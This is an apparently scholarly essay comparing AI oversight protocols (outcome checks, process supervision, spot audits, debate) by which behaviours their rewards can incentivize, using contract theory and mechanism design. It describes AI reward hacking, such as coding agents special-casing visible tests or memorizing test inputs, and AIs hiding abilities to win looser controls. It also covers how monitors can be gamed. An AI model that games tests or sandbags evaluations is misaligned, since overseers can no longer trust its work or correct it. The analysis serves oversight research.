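# Comparing Oversight Protocols by the Behaviours They Can Incentivize

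## Oversight protocols and the two ways of comparing them

An oversight protocol is a procedure for supervising an AI system whose work the overseer cannot fully check. It turns what the AI did into a record the overseer can see, such as a test result or the transcript of an argument, and permits certain rewards based on that record. Developers train AI systems on those rewards, so the protocol helps determine what kind of system they produce. The general problem is called scalable oversight. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* as correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when people cannot efficiently judge it.

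Some tasks need no special protocol. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a photograph. Nobody can demonstrate a robot's backflip, but anyone can judge whether it was done well. On harder tasks, the overseer may read a complete, well-explained answer and still miss the flaw in it. The volume of work to review is a further problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the quantity threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argue that sophisticated programming solutions are now easier to produce than to check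 reliably, the reverse of an old rule of thumb.

In reinforcement learning, the AI attempts a task many times in slightly different ways, a reward rule gives each attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts resembling the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer's intentions affect this process only through the scores, so training reinforces a wrong solution that scores well and discourages a correct one that scores badly. Given enough attempts, and enough variety among them, the process tends toward whichever behaviour has the highest expected reward. "Behaviour" here means a complete way of acting on a task, including steps the overseer never sees. This is an idealization, since real training can settle on a different behaviour, but if the reward favours the wrong behaviour, better training will not fix the problem.

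### One bug, three behaviours

Suppose a company asks an AI to fix a bug in its billing software, which charges some customers the wrong amount in leap years. The company supplies three tests, each with a date and the correct charge for it. The AI can behave in one of three ways:

- F: it finds the faulty calculation and repairs it, so that the software charges the right amount on every date.
- T: it special-cases the tests, adding lines that recognise the three test dates and return the expected charges. The fault stays where it was.
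- N: it does nothing.

The company wants F, but coding agents do produce T, extreme as it may look. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with one set of tests visible and another hidden. One agent's "compiler" (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) was 2,900 lines built around a table of memorized test inputs. Milder versions are common. When the Qwen Team ran an automated review of one model's attempts at coding tasks, it flagged overfitting to the visible tests in 30 percent of them. Those attempts succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts, so overfitting often failed even as the tests measured success.

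### The four protocols

An outcome check rewards only the final result. For the billing bug, the overseer runs the three tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, so F and T both get 1. Such checks are easy to run at scale, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts training on automatically checkable results, such as tests for code and machine-checked proofs, among the core drivers of recent AI progress.

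Process supervision rewards the individual steps the AI took to reach its result. For the billing bug, the overseer would look at which files the AI opened, what it thought the cause was and which lines it changed, and would score each step. According to work cited in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this can work better than rewarding only the final answer in mathematical reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cautions, however, that open-ended tasks often lack steps with a checkable right answer.

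A spot audit applies a thorough check to a random fraction of cases. The company might have a senior engineer read one fix in ten line by line, and withhold the reward or impose a penalty if the engineer finds T. The other nine get only the ordinary tests, and the AI does not know in advance which fix the engineer will read.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In Irving and colleagues' version, both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. One debater's win is the other's loss. If the first AI says the billing fix is sound, the second can name a date on which the software still overcharges, and the judge only has to test that date.

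Outcome checks are routine, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

### What the overseer learns and what the AI gains

We can ask two questions about any of these protocols. The information question is how much the overseer can learn from the record about what the AI did. The incentive question is which behaviours the overseer could make the AI's single best choice, using a reward rule that depends only on that record.

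A protocol can leave the judge well informed without giving the AI any incentive to tell the truth, even though an overseer who learns more can reward more accurately. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks whichever answer it likes and the judge fully believes it. Current language models mostly give true answers when free to choose (on a sample of school mathematics problems, one model argued for the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time), so the judge ends up well informed. Measured by the judge's accuracy, OpenTrust would beat any protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong AI. But the AI would have been rewarded just as much for lying. The judge's accuracy comes entirely from the model's existing habits, which the protocol does nothing to maintain.

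They instead score the protocol by how much more an AI earns when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in logarithmic score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. For OpenTrust, it is log 1 − log 1, or zero.

This measure covers only part of the incentive question. It compares two behaviours under one fixed scoring rule, and the experimenters have to simulate the lying AI by instructing a present-day model to argue for the false answer. The full question covers everything the AI could do and every reward rule the protocol permits. The behaviours that pass a separate formal test make up the protocol's incentivizable set.

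### Strict optimality, ties and equilibrium

A behaviour is strictly optimal when it earns a higher expected reward than every other available behaviour. The expected reward is the average over chance events, such as whether the case is audited. If F earns 0.9 on average, T earns 0.6 and N earns 0, then F is strictly optimal. The reward gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest expected rewards, which is 0.3 here.

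Whether a protocol makes a behaviour strictly optimal depends on which behaviours are available to the AI. An AI too limited to think of special-casing the tests can choose only F or N, so a plain outcome check makes F strictly optimal. Once the AI discovers T, F is no longer strictly optimal under the same check.

Two behaviours tie when they earn the same expected reward. Under the outcome check, F and T tie at 1, and raising the reward for a pass does not break the tie because both receive the increase. Something other than the reward then determines which one the AI adopts, perhaps which is easier to stumble on during training or which is closer to what the model did before. Ties can also occur when the results look satisfactory. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict may still leave a debater free to choose which true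 arguments to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater with some other aim can use that freedom without getting the verdict wrong. AISI list a related worry under the name "exploitable search". When several solutions earn the same reward, an AI with a harmful side-objective can keep picking the ones that serve it, such as plausible research advice that opens the way to a later exploit.

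Analysing debate also requires the concept of an equilibrium, because a debater's reward depends on what its opponent does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, they hope both debaters will try to tell the truth in every equilibrium. They treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Even in an equilibrium, a player might be able to switch strategies without losing anything. A dominant strategy is safer to rely on, since it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a debate protocol with this stronger kind of guarantee.

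### Earlier work on the incentive question

Economists have studied the incentive question for decades in contract theory, where an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries and must pay based on results. They call a behaviour "implementable" if some payment scheme can bring it about, which is close in meaning to "incentivizable". In a worked example from *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024), an employer who inspects at random, with probability 3/7, gets the desired action and does better than one who always inspects, because inspecting costs money. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. The agent can follow the rules or profit by deviating from them, and the overseer sees noisy audit signals and decides whether to restrict the agent's access.

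*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) is the closest published work to the comparison across protocols. It characterizes which behaviours a designer can implement through rewards without knowing the AI's preferences or abilities. In its model, an AI can hide a skill but cannot fake one, so a strong system can pass for a weak one but not the reverse. The paper also compares three ways for a weak monitor to govern a stronger AI: allowing or blocking its action, giving it a menu of permitted actions, or setting its rewards. The model differs from the problem here in that the AI already has preferences of its own, and the reward is added to them. More importantly, the general reward schedule can depend directly on the AI's action and on the true state of the world. An overseer who sees only three passed tests cannot reward F and T differently, and that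 restriction causes most of the difficulty of oversight.

Computer scientists came to the question through proof systems, in which a powerful prover supplies an answer with support for it and a weaker verifier checks it. The usual guarantee concerns what the verifier accepts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) restates that guarantee as a game in which the first prover's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, the second's is the probability that it does not, and the prover with the correct side has the higher expected payoff. Within AI safety, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) has the incentive question in its title. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured incentives in a small trial, with 100 questions and one judge model, and found that debate favoured truthful answers more than the other protocols they tried. AISI's agenda *Economic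 Theory and Game Theory* invites economists to apply mechanism design and the theory of strategic disclosure to the same problems.

No published paper appears to compare outcome checks, process supervision, spot audits and debate using the same incentive test. The results on each protocol in the following sections come from the literature, but the ranking of the four and the analysis of F, T and N under each are new here. The ranking covers what rewards could achieve in principle. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it premature to rank debate and process supervision for agents in production on the evidence from actual systems, and the incentive analysis here does not replace the missing trials.

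### Complexity classes

Much of the theory of debate measures a protocol by the set of problems it lets a weak judge settle. This set is described as a complexity class, meaning the problems a computer can solve or check within a given limit on time or memory. A limit is "polynomial" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Five classes matter here, and each contains the one before it.

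- P: problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP: problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution.
- PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns.
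- EXP: problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which can double with every symbol added to the problem.
- NEXP: problems whose "yes" answers have a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

Filling in a Sudoku grid can be painstaking, but checking a finished one takes seconds, an example Basu and Sabin (2026) use in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though this remains unproved, as Lance Fortnow noted on 3 December 2026 in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that NP is larger at 96 percent, even after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that a central NP problem requires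 exponential time.

Irving and colleagues used these classes to compare ways of using a limited judge, whom they modelled as a polynomial-time algorithm. A judge working unaided can answer questions in P. One who checks an answer and a proof from a single AI can handle questions in NP, and one who hears a debate of polynomial length can handle those in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Debate might help a judge in the way that playing out a game of Go helps a novice, who cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

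How far this applies to real AI systems is debatable. The classes describe the hardest cases of a problem, and Fortnow observes that P and NP could differ even if existing software handles the cases people care about well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that an AI's main advantage over its overseers will be computing power. They think it more likely that the AI will have learned facts about the world that people have not. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, the likely reason is that it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

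## Which behaviours a protocol can make strictly optimal

If an AI has finitely many behaviours to choose from, weighted averages of probabilities are enough to determine exactly which ones a protocol can make strictly optimal. This mathematics is simpler than that of complexity classes, which sort problems by what a judge can settle.

### The weighted-average test

Under a given protocol, each behaviour b produces each possible record x with some probability, written P(x | b). Together these probabilities form the behaviour's distribution over records, and for the purpose of incentives a protocol is just a map from behaviours to distributions. The designer chooses a reward rule r, which attaches a number r(x) to each record. The expected reward of b is then

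R(b) = Σ P(x | b) · r(x), summed over all records x.

A behaviour is incentivizable if some reward rule gives it a higher R than every other behaviour. Suppose for now that the designer may attach any number to any record, and that the AI has no preferences apart from the reward. Then a behaviour is incentivizable exactly when its distribution is not a weighted average of the other behaviours' distributions. (The weights are zero or more and add up to one.)

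Half of the proof shows that b cannot be strictly optimal if its distribution is a weighted average of the other behaviours' distributions. In that case, R(b) is the same weighted average of their expected rewards under any reward rule. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one other behaviour has an expected reward at least as high as b's.

For the other half, we can treat each distribution as a point in a space with one axis per record. The weighted averages of the other behaviours' points form their convex hull, a flat-sided shape without dents. If b's point lies outside the hull, some point q of the hull is nearest to it, and we can set the reward for each record to b's probability for that record minus q's. The plane through q at a right angle to the line between q and b is called a separating hyperplane. No point of the hull lies on b's side of this plane, because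 a shape without dents that crossed the plane toward b would contain a point nearer to b than q is. So no other behaviour has a higher expected reward than q would, while b's expected reward exceeds q's by the square of the distance between them. This reward rule therefore makes b strictly optimal.

For the billing bug, the tests-only check produces one of two records, pass or fail. F and T always pass, so both have the distribution (1, 0), while N always fails and has (0, 1). F's distribution is a weighted average of the other two with all the weight on T, which rules F out. T is ruled out in the same way, with all the weight on F. Only N is incentivizable, and only by a rule that rewards failing the tests more than passing them. If the company requires the reward for a pass to be at least as high as the reward for a failure, no behaviour is incentivizable.

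A small difference between the distributions is enough to change this. Suppose the company adds a secret fourth date, on which the special-cased software charges the right amount 60 percent of the time. The distributions are now (1, 0) for F, (0.6, 0.4) for T and (0, 1) for N. The nearest point to F in the convex hull of T and N is T, so the recipe from the proof gives a reward of 0.4 for a pass and −0.4 for a failure. F earns 0.4, T earns 0.08 and N earns −0.4.

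### What a coarse record rules out

When the only possible records are pass and fail, a behaviour's distribution over records is determined by its probability of passing. A behaviour can be strictly optimal only if that probability is higher than that of every other behaviour, or lower than that of every other. A pass/fail check can therefore incentivize at most two behaviours, however many the AI has.

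This is a problem when the company wants the AI to do something only some of the time. Suppose the AI should consult an engineer before risky fixes and make routine ones alone. Three fixes in ten are risky, and the record shows only whether the AI consulted anyone. The wanted behaviour consults with probability 0.3, which is a weighted average of 1 (always consulting) and 0 (never consulting). A net reward for consulting makes it best to always consult, a net penalty makes it best to never consult, and a reward of zero makes all behaviours equally good. To make the wanted behaviour strictly optimal, the overseer also needs some information about the risk.

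At the other extreme, if every behaviour leaves a distinct record, a protocol can incentivize any of them. A related result holds in reinforcement learning, where the reward usually depends on the current situation and the action taken in it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that such a reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current situation.

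The form of the reward rule can limit which behaviours a protocol can make strictly optimal, even when the record is complete. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask when a reward can make each of several acceptable policies optimal and every other policy strictly worse. In one of their examples, an agent faces two situations and picks action 1 or 2 in each. The designer accepts any combination except action 2 in both. If the three acceptable combinations tie, switching to action 2 in either situation leaves the reward unchanged, so switching in both does too, and the forbidden combination also ties. The designer can keep it strictly last only by letting the acceptable combinations earn different amounts of reward. Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

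### Randomized behaviours

Sometimes a designer wants the AI to behave unpredictably, for instance by rechecking a random tenth of its earlier fixes. No reward on records can make such randomized behaviour strictly optimal. A randomized behaviour follows each of several fixed behaviours with some probability, so its expected reward is a weighted average of theirs, and at least one of them earns at least as much. The randomized behaviour can therefore be optimal only if it ties with all of them.

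Scoring a hundred fixes together still cannot make random rechecking strictly optimal. A fixed schedule that rechecks ten particular fixes can produce the right total too, and some fixed schedule always scores at least as well as choosing by chance. Randomizing can be strictly best only if its reward is not an average of the rewards for the schedules it chooses among. For example, a designer who can read the model's probability of rechecking directly could subtract from the reward the squared distance between that probability and one tenth, which would make the random policy strictly best. Otherwise, in any equilibrium where the AI or its auditor must randomize, the options it randomizes among have equal expected reward.

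### Adding the AI's own preferences

An AI may also have preferences that don't come from the reward, perhaps from earlier training. Let g(b) be the private gain from behaviour b, so that the AI maximizes R(b) + g(b). A behaviour is then incentivizable unless some mixture of the other behaviours produces the same distribution over records and at least as much private gain on average.

Such a mixture would earn at least as much as b under every reward rule, so one of its members would too. Nothing else can rule b out, which we can show by adding an axis for private gain to the earlier picture. Consider the region containing all mixtures of the other behaviours and every point directly below them. If b's point lies outside this region, a plane separates the two, as before. If private gain has a nonzero weight in the plane's equation, dividing by that weight yields the reward rule. If the weight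 is zero, b already has a lead on the records alone, and the designer can multiply the rewards until that lead outweighs any difference in private gain. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) draws this picture upside down, with costs instead of gains. Its curve shows the lowest cost at which a worker can produce each distribution by choosing actions at random, and an action above the curve cannot be incentivized.

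Suppose an AI fixing the billing bug slightly prefers a real repair to special-casing the tests, with private gains of 0.1 for F, 0 for T and 0.3 for N. Under the tests-only check, only T produces the same records as F, and T's private gain is smaller, so F is now incentivizable. Any reward above 0.2 for passing the tests makes F strictly optimal. But if the AI gains 0 from F and 0.1 from T because special-casing is less work, T is incentivizable and F is not. In both cases, F and T earn the same reward, so the difference between them stays at 0.1 however large the reward is. The company therefore depends on a preference that it did not create and cannot strengthen through this check.

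A behaviour that satisfies the original weighted-average test can be incentivized more reliably, because a large enough reward can outweigh any opposing preference. If rewards are capped, the reward gap determines how strong a preference the designer can overcome.

### The economists' version, and why it allows ties

A similar test appears in economics in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991). In its model, each action takes the worker some effort, and pay depends on a signal. *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models* (Sekiguchi, 2001) restates the result that an action is implementable if and only if no mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of signals with strictly less effort on average. If such a mixture exists, the worker can switch to it and save effort while receiving the same expected pay under any contract. Sekiguchi finds it more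 surprising that the converse holds, so that some contract implements the action whenever no such mixture exists.

Hermalin and Katz also give a simpler sufficient condition, the weighted-average test, which requires the action's distribution to lie outside the convex hull of the others'. Sekiguchi derives from it that an action is implementable if some signal is more likely under that action than under any other, because the employer can pay for that signal.

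The economists' full condition is weaker than strict optimality. It rules out an action only when the imitation costs strictly less, but an imitation that costs the same also prevents strict optimality. The difference is largest when effort costs nothing. An employer can then pay the same wage whatever happens, so every action is optimal and counts as implementable, including F under the tests-only check. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) makes this explicit by defining implementability "up to tiebreaking".

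Contracts that save money naturally produce ties. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) observes that the cheapest ordinary contract for an action always leaves the worker indifferent between that action and some alternative, because the employer reduces the pay until one of the constraints binds. In an example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), the best contract leaves the worker indifferent among all the available actions. Economists then assume that the worker breaks the tie in the employer's favour. This assumption is reasonable for wages, because a slightly larger payment would usually break the tie, but much less reasonable for training an AI, where ties need not break in the designer's favour and reducing the reward saves no money.

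The answer is easy to compute in either version if the lists of behaviours and records are short. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* describes a method, dating back to Grossman and Hart in 1983, that solves one linear program per action. (A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.) For strict optimality, the program can find the reward rule, with rewards between 0 and 1, that gives the behaviour the largest lead over the next-best behaviour. The behaviour is incentivizable if that lead is above zero.

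Dütting and colleagues show that part of the test does not apply to a different kind of agent. In their example, one action leads to outcome 2, another leads to outcome 3, and each costs the worker 1. The employer wants a third action, which leads to either outcome with equal probability and costs 3. No ordinary contract can bring it about, because tossing a coin to choose between the first two actions gives the same outcome probabilities at a third of the cost. Suppose the employer instead announces that one of the two outcomes will pay 6, but not which. A worker who judges each action by its worst case expects nothing from either of the first two actions and 3 from the third. That payment only covers the cost of the third action, so the worker is willing to take it but would do equally well by doing nothing. This method fails if the worker can mix actions, because a coin toss between the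 first two guarantees an expected payment of 3 at a cost of only 1. It also fails on an AI trained to maximize average reward, which has no special aversion to the worst case.

These results all hold the protocol fixed and vary the payments. *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) also varies the signal, and characterizes the actions that at least one signal could implement.

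### Unknown preferences and hidden abilities

So far we have assumed that the designer knows the AI's private gains and which behaviours are available to it. Bergemann and colleagues drop both assumptions. They describe an AI by its type, which consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the private information it will receive. The designer knows only how likely each type is.

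The AI first reports its type. In practice, this report could be any behaviour before deployment that the developer responds to, such as evaluation scores or a record on probation. An AI can claim to be a given type only if it can pass every evaluation that type could pass, so it can hide skills but not fake them. The designer then recommends a plan, which gives an action for each thing the AI might learn. Finally, the AI receives its private information and acts. Its reward can depend on both its report and its action.

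The designer has to secure honesty and obedience together, because otherwise an AI could pretend to be weak to obtain a lenient reward schedule, then disobey the plan that comes with it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which reporting honestly and then obeying is optimal. Economists call this kind of result a revelation principle. The formal model also applies to AIs that don't scheme. If retraining removes only the misconduct that developers detect, it can leave behind an AI that misbehaves when unobserved, without any explicit strategy.

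### The two cycle conditions

Suppose the reward can depend on the AI's report and action but not on the state. Bergemann and colleagues give two conditions, one for obedience and one for honesty, that determine which plans such rewards can support.

The obedience condition applies to an AI that learns something privately before it acts. It covers every loop that can be formed from the things the AI might learn. At each point in a loop, we subtract the AI's own payoff for the action prescribed at the next point from its own payoff for the action prescribed at the current one. The sum of these differences around the loop must not be negative. Rewards cancel in this sum because each prescribed action's reward is added once and subtracted once.

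The loop in the consulting example has two cases, risky fixes and routine ones. The plan is to consult on risky fixes and go ahead alone on routine ones. Suppose the AI's private payoff is 0 for consulting, 3 for going ahead alone on a risky fix, and 1 for going ahead alone on a routine one. Adding the payoff differences between following the plan and doing the opposite gives (0 − 3) + (1 − 0) = −2, so rewards cannot support the plan. A bonus for consulting would have to be at least 3 to work on risky fixes and at most 1 to avoid needless consulting on routine ones. If going ahead alone is instead worth 1 on risky fixes and 3 on routine ones, the sum is 2, and any bonus greater than 1 and less than 3 makes the plan strictly optimal.

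When going ahead is worth 2 in both cases, the sum is zero and the condition holds. But only a bonus of exactly 2 supports the plan, and that bonus leaves the AI indifferent on every fix. The stricter test with private preferences rejects the plan because a mixture that consults on every fix with probability 0.3 and on none with probability 0.7 has the same records and the same average private gain per fix, 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

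The main characterization of Bergemann and colleagues allows ties. They mostly ask whether the desired outcome is an equilibrium, and leave the question of whether it is the only one to future work. For an AI with no preferences of its own, every term in the obedience condition is zero, so every plan satisfies it. The condition helps show how far rewards can override or exploit an AI's preferences, but it cannot replace the weighted-average test when the worry is that two behaviours earn the same reward.

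The honesty condition works the same way, with types in place of private information. It applies to loops in which each type can imitate the next. For each type, the difference is the value it gets from its own reward schedule minus the value it could get from the next type's schedule. These differences must again add up to zero or more around the loop. If two types with equal abilities each value the other's schedule 1 point above their own, the sum is −2, and no extra payment for claiming to be one type or the other can keep both honest.

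A strong AI and a weaker one can never belong to the same loop, because the weaker one cannot imitate the stronger. So when rewards are unrestricted, the designer can always stop a strong AI from hiding its abilities by adding a large enough bonus for demonstrating them, which the weaker AI cannot claim. The honesty condition therefore constrains only types that can imitate each other, such as those with the same abilities and different preferences.

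A linear program can check both conditions for a given plan in polynomial time. Its variables are the rewards, each type's payoff from honesty, and the payoff each type could get by lying and then acting as it pleased. Finding the best plan is harder, since there may be too many plans to check one by one.

Some constructions create strict incentives. In one, two AIs each receive a high or low signal. Both signals are high in one state of the world, and exactly one is high in the other. The designer scores each AI's report by how well the beliefs an AI would hold after receiving the reported signal predict the other AI's report. If the other AI is honest, an honest report scores 2/9 more on average than a lie, whichever signal the AI received. Honesty scores 5/9 and lying 1/3 after a high signal, and 1 and 7/9 after a low one. The designer doesn't need to know which signals the AIs received,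 but must be able to see their actions and forbid the wrong ones.

### When the designer can only grant permissions

A developer may have only permissions, and no bonus, to give for demonstrated ability. Bergemann and colleagues model this with a state that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The human wants the AI's action to equal the state, the AI prefers an action higher than the state by some bias, and the AI's abilities limit how high an action it can take. The developer caps the action based on the AI's evaluation results.

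The ideal cap for an AI with a bias of 0.4 is 0.6. A weaker AI that has a bias of only 0.1 and cannot take actions above 0.8 needs no cap below 0.8. The stronger, more biased AI then gains by failing the evaluation, because this raises its cap from 0.6 to 0.8. If bias always rises with ability, the developer can do no better than set one cap for every AI, and evaluations don't help. If bias falls with ability, stronger AIs should get looser caps, so none of them gains by hiding its strength, and the developer does as well as if it knew every AI's type.

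*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to an AI that acts repeatedly and whose abilities and preferences may change. Future permissions then become rewards themselves, and the AI can combine a false report now with a new choice of action later.

### What the designer can measure

Bergemann and colleagues sort mechanisms by how precisely the designer can measure the AI's action and the state of the world. The table summarises their classification, assuming that rewards and prohibitions are otherwise unrestricted.

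| | No measure of the state | Coarse measure of the state | Exact measure of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure of the action | Rewards achieve nothing | Scores can draw out beliefs only as far as the measure separates them | Scores can draw out beliefs about the state, but not preferences or abilities |
| Coarse measure of the action | Actions that look alike earn the same | Rewards respond to both coarse measures | Rewards for groups of similar-looking actions can vary with the state |
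| Exact measure of the action | Each action has one reward, the same in every state | Each action's reward varies with a rough signal of the state | Every action has its own reward in every state, and the human gets the ideal outcome |

The tests-only check belongs in the middle row, because F and T are different actions that look alike. The cycle conditions belong in the bottom left cell, where the overseer can see exactly what the AI did but not whether the circumstances called for it. Many oversight problems combine both kinds of ignorance. For example, a reviewer may miss part of what a coding agent changed and also misjudge what the software needed.

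### A weak monitor over a stronger AI

The same model of states and biases can describe scalable oversight. A strong AI sees the state and acts with bias b. A weak monitor cannot see the state, but it can tell how biased the strong AI is, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, w. The human's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state, and the human chooses how much power to give the monitor.

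Under permissions, the monitor either lets the strong AI act freely or imposes the fixed action 1/2. The fixed action gives the human an average loss of 1/12. Under delegation, the permitted actions typically have a cap or a floor. Under rewards, the monitor's best choice is a reward of −2(b − w) per unit of action, which replaces the strong AI's bias with the monitor's. The human's loss is then w², regardless of the strong AI's original bias.

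Bergemann and colleagues work through a case in which the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the strong AI's is either 0 or 0.3. Their formulas give these losses for the human:

| Monitor's power | Strong AI unbiased | Strong AI has bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0 | 0.090 |
| Delegation | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The monitor always does at least as well with more power, but the human should grant more power only if the strong AI is likely enough to be biased. Permissions are best when the probability of bias is below about 9 percent, delegation is best between about 9 and 12 percent, and rewards are best above that. If the strong AI is unbiased, a monitor that controls the rewards does harm by introducing an error.

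The human can do even better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, each of which cancels one possible value of the strong AI's bias. By choosing a schedule, the monitor in effect reports the bias. The schedules also permit two extreme actions, one far above the normal range and one far below it. If the report is accurate, the strong AI has no reason to take either. If the monitor understates the bias, the strong AI takes the high extreme action when the state is high, and if the monitor overstates it, the strong AI takes the low one when the state is low.

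In the example, a monitor with bias 0.1 would like to report the strong AI's bias as 0.2 when it is 0.3, which would leave the strong AI with the monitor's own bias of 0.1. If the high extreme action is 1.8, this lie raises the monitor's payoff by about 0.009 in ordinary states but lowers it by about 0.055 in the top tenth of states, where the strong AI takes the extreme action. Bergemann and colleagues prove that accurate reporting is the monitor's only optimal choice, and that the strong AI then matches the state, with ties only in cases of probability zero. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

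This guarantee is strict, even though the monitor is biased and weaker than the AI it oversees. It requires that the monitor know the strong AI's bias exactly and that rewards depend on the exact action. The tests-only check rules out such rewards.

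## Why revealing more is not the same as incentivizing more

Knowing more about how the AI handled the billing bug does not always let an overseer reward it better. It does under one way of measuring "more", but not under two common ones, judge accuracy and bits.

### Three measures of what a record reveals

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which an overseer who has seen the record answers a given question correctly. Suppose that F, T and N are equally likely and the overseer sees only whether the three tests passed. A failure always means N, and a pass is equally likely to mean F or T, so the overseer can name the behaviour two thirds of the time. How much the test results help depends on the question. If the overseer only has to say whether the bug is really fixed, always answering "no" is right two thirds of the time, and seeing the test results doesn't improve on that.

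Mutual information is the average amount by which the record reduces the overseer's uncertainty. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If three behaviours are equally likely, the overseer starts with log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of uncertainty. A failed test removes all of it, while a pass, which occurs two thirds of the time, leaves one bit. An average of 2/3 of a bit therefore remains, so the tests reveal 1.585 − 2/3 = 0.918 bits.

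The Blackwell order, proposed by the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s, compares records without specifying a question or any odds. Record A ranks at least as high as record B if someone holding A could produce B by adding noise. Formally, this requires a table of probabilities K(x, y), the same for every behaviour, such that replacing each A-record x with a B-record y with probability K(x, y) gives B's distribution under every behaviour. B is then called a "garbling" of A. An audit of 10 percent of cases is a garbling of an audit of 20 percent, because the overseer can discard half the reports at random.

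*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) restates Blackwell's theorem that B is a garbling, or noisy copy, of A exactly when A is at least as useful as B for every decision, whatever the payoffs and the odds. It is easy to show that A is at least as useful when B is a garbling of it, since the holder of A can make the noisy copy and then decide as the holder of B would. The converse is much harder to prove.

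### A noisy copy never incentivizes more

The easy half of the argument carries over to rewards. Suppose B is a garbling of A, and some reward rule s makes a behaviour strictly optimal under B. The designer can use A instead and pay, for each record x, the average reward that its noisy copies would have earned:

r(x) = Σ K(x, y) · s(y), summed over all B-records y.

The expected reward of behaviour b under A is then

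Σ P_A(x | b) · r(x) = Σ P_B(y | b) · s(y),

which is what b earned under B. Every behaviour keeps its expected reward, so the same behaviour wins by the same margin. If s stays between 0 and 1, so does r, because it is an average of values of s. The result also survives when the AI has preferences of its own, since changing the record leaves those alone.

The proof assumes that the designer may use the rule r, and that the AI can choose from the same behaviours under both protocols. The second assumption can fail if the AI can also see the richer record. For example, an AI that can read the three test dates can special-case them, which it might otherwise be unable to do.

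### More bits, fewer incentivizable behaviours

The company could instead use an audit, in which a senior engineer reads one fix in ten and always works out whether it was F, T or N. The company records nothing about the other nine. The audit resolves all the uncertainty a tenth of the time, so it reveals 0.1 × 1.585 = 0.158 bits on average. An overseer who guesses when there is no report will name the behaviour correctly in 40 percent of cases. The tests score far higher on both measures, with 0.918 bits and 67 percent.

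But the tests can incentivize only N, because F and T produce the same record. The audit can incentivize all three, because each behaviour sometimes produces a report that the other two never do, and rewarding only that report makes the behaviour strictly optimal.

All 0.918 bits from the tests concern whether the AI did N, so they don't help separate F from T, the distinction the company cares about. The audit's few bits are spread over every distinction, including this one.

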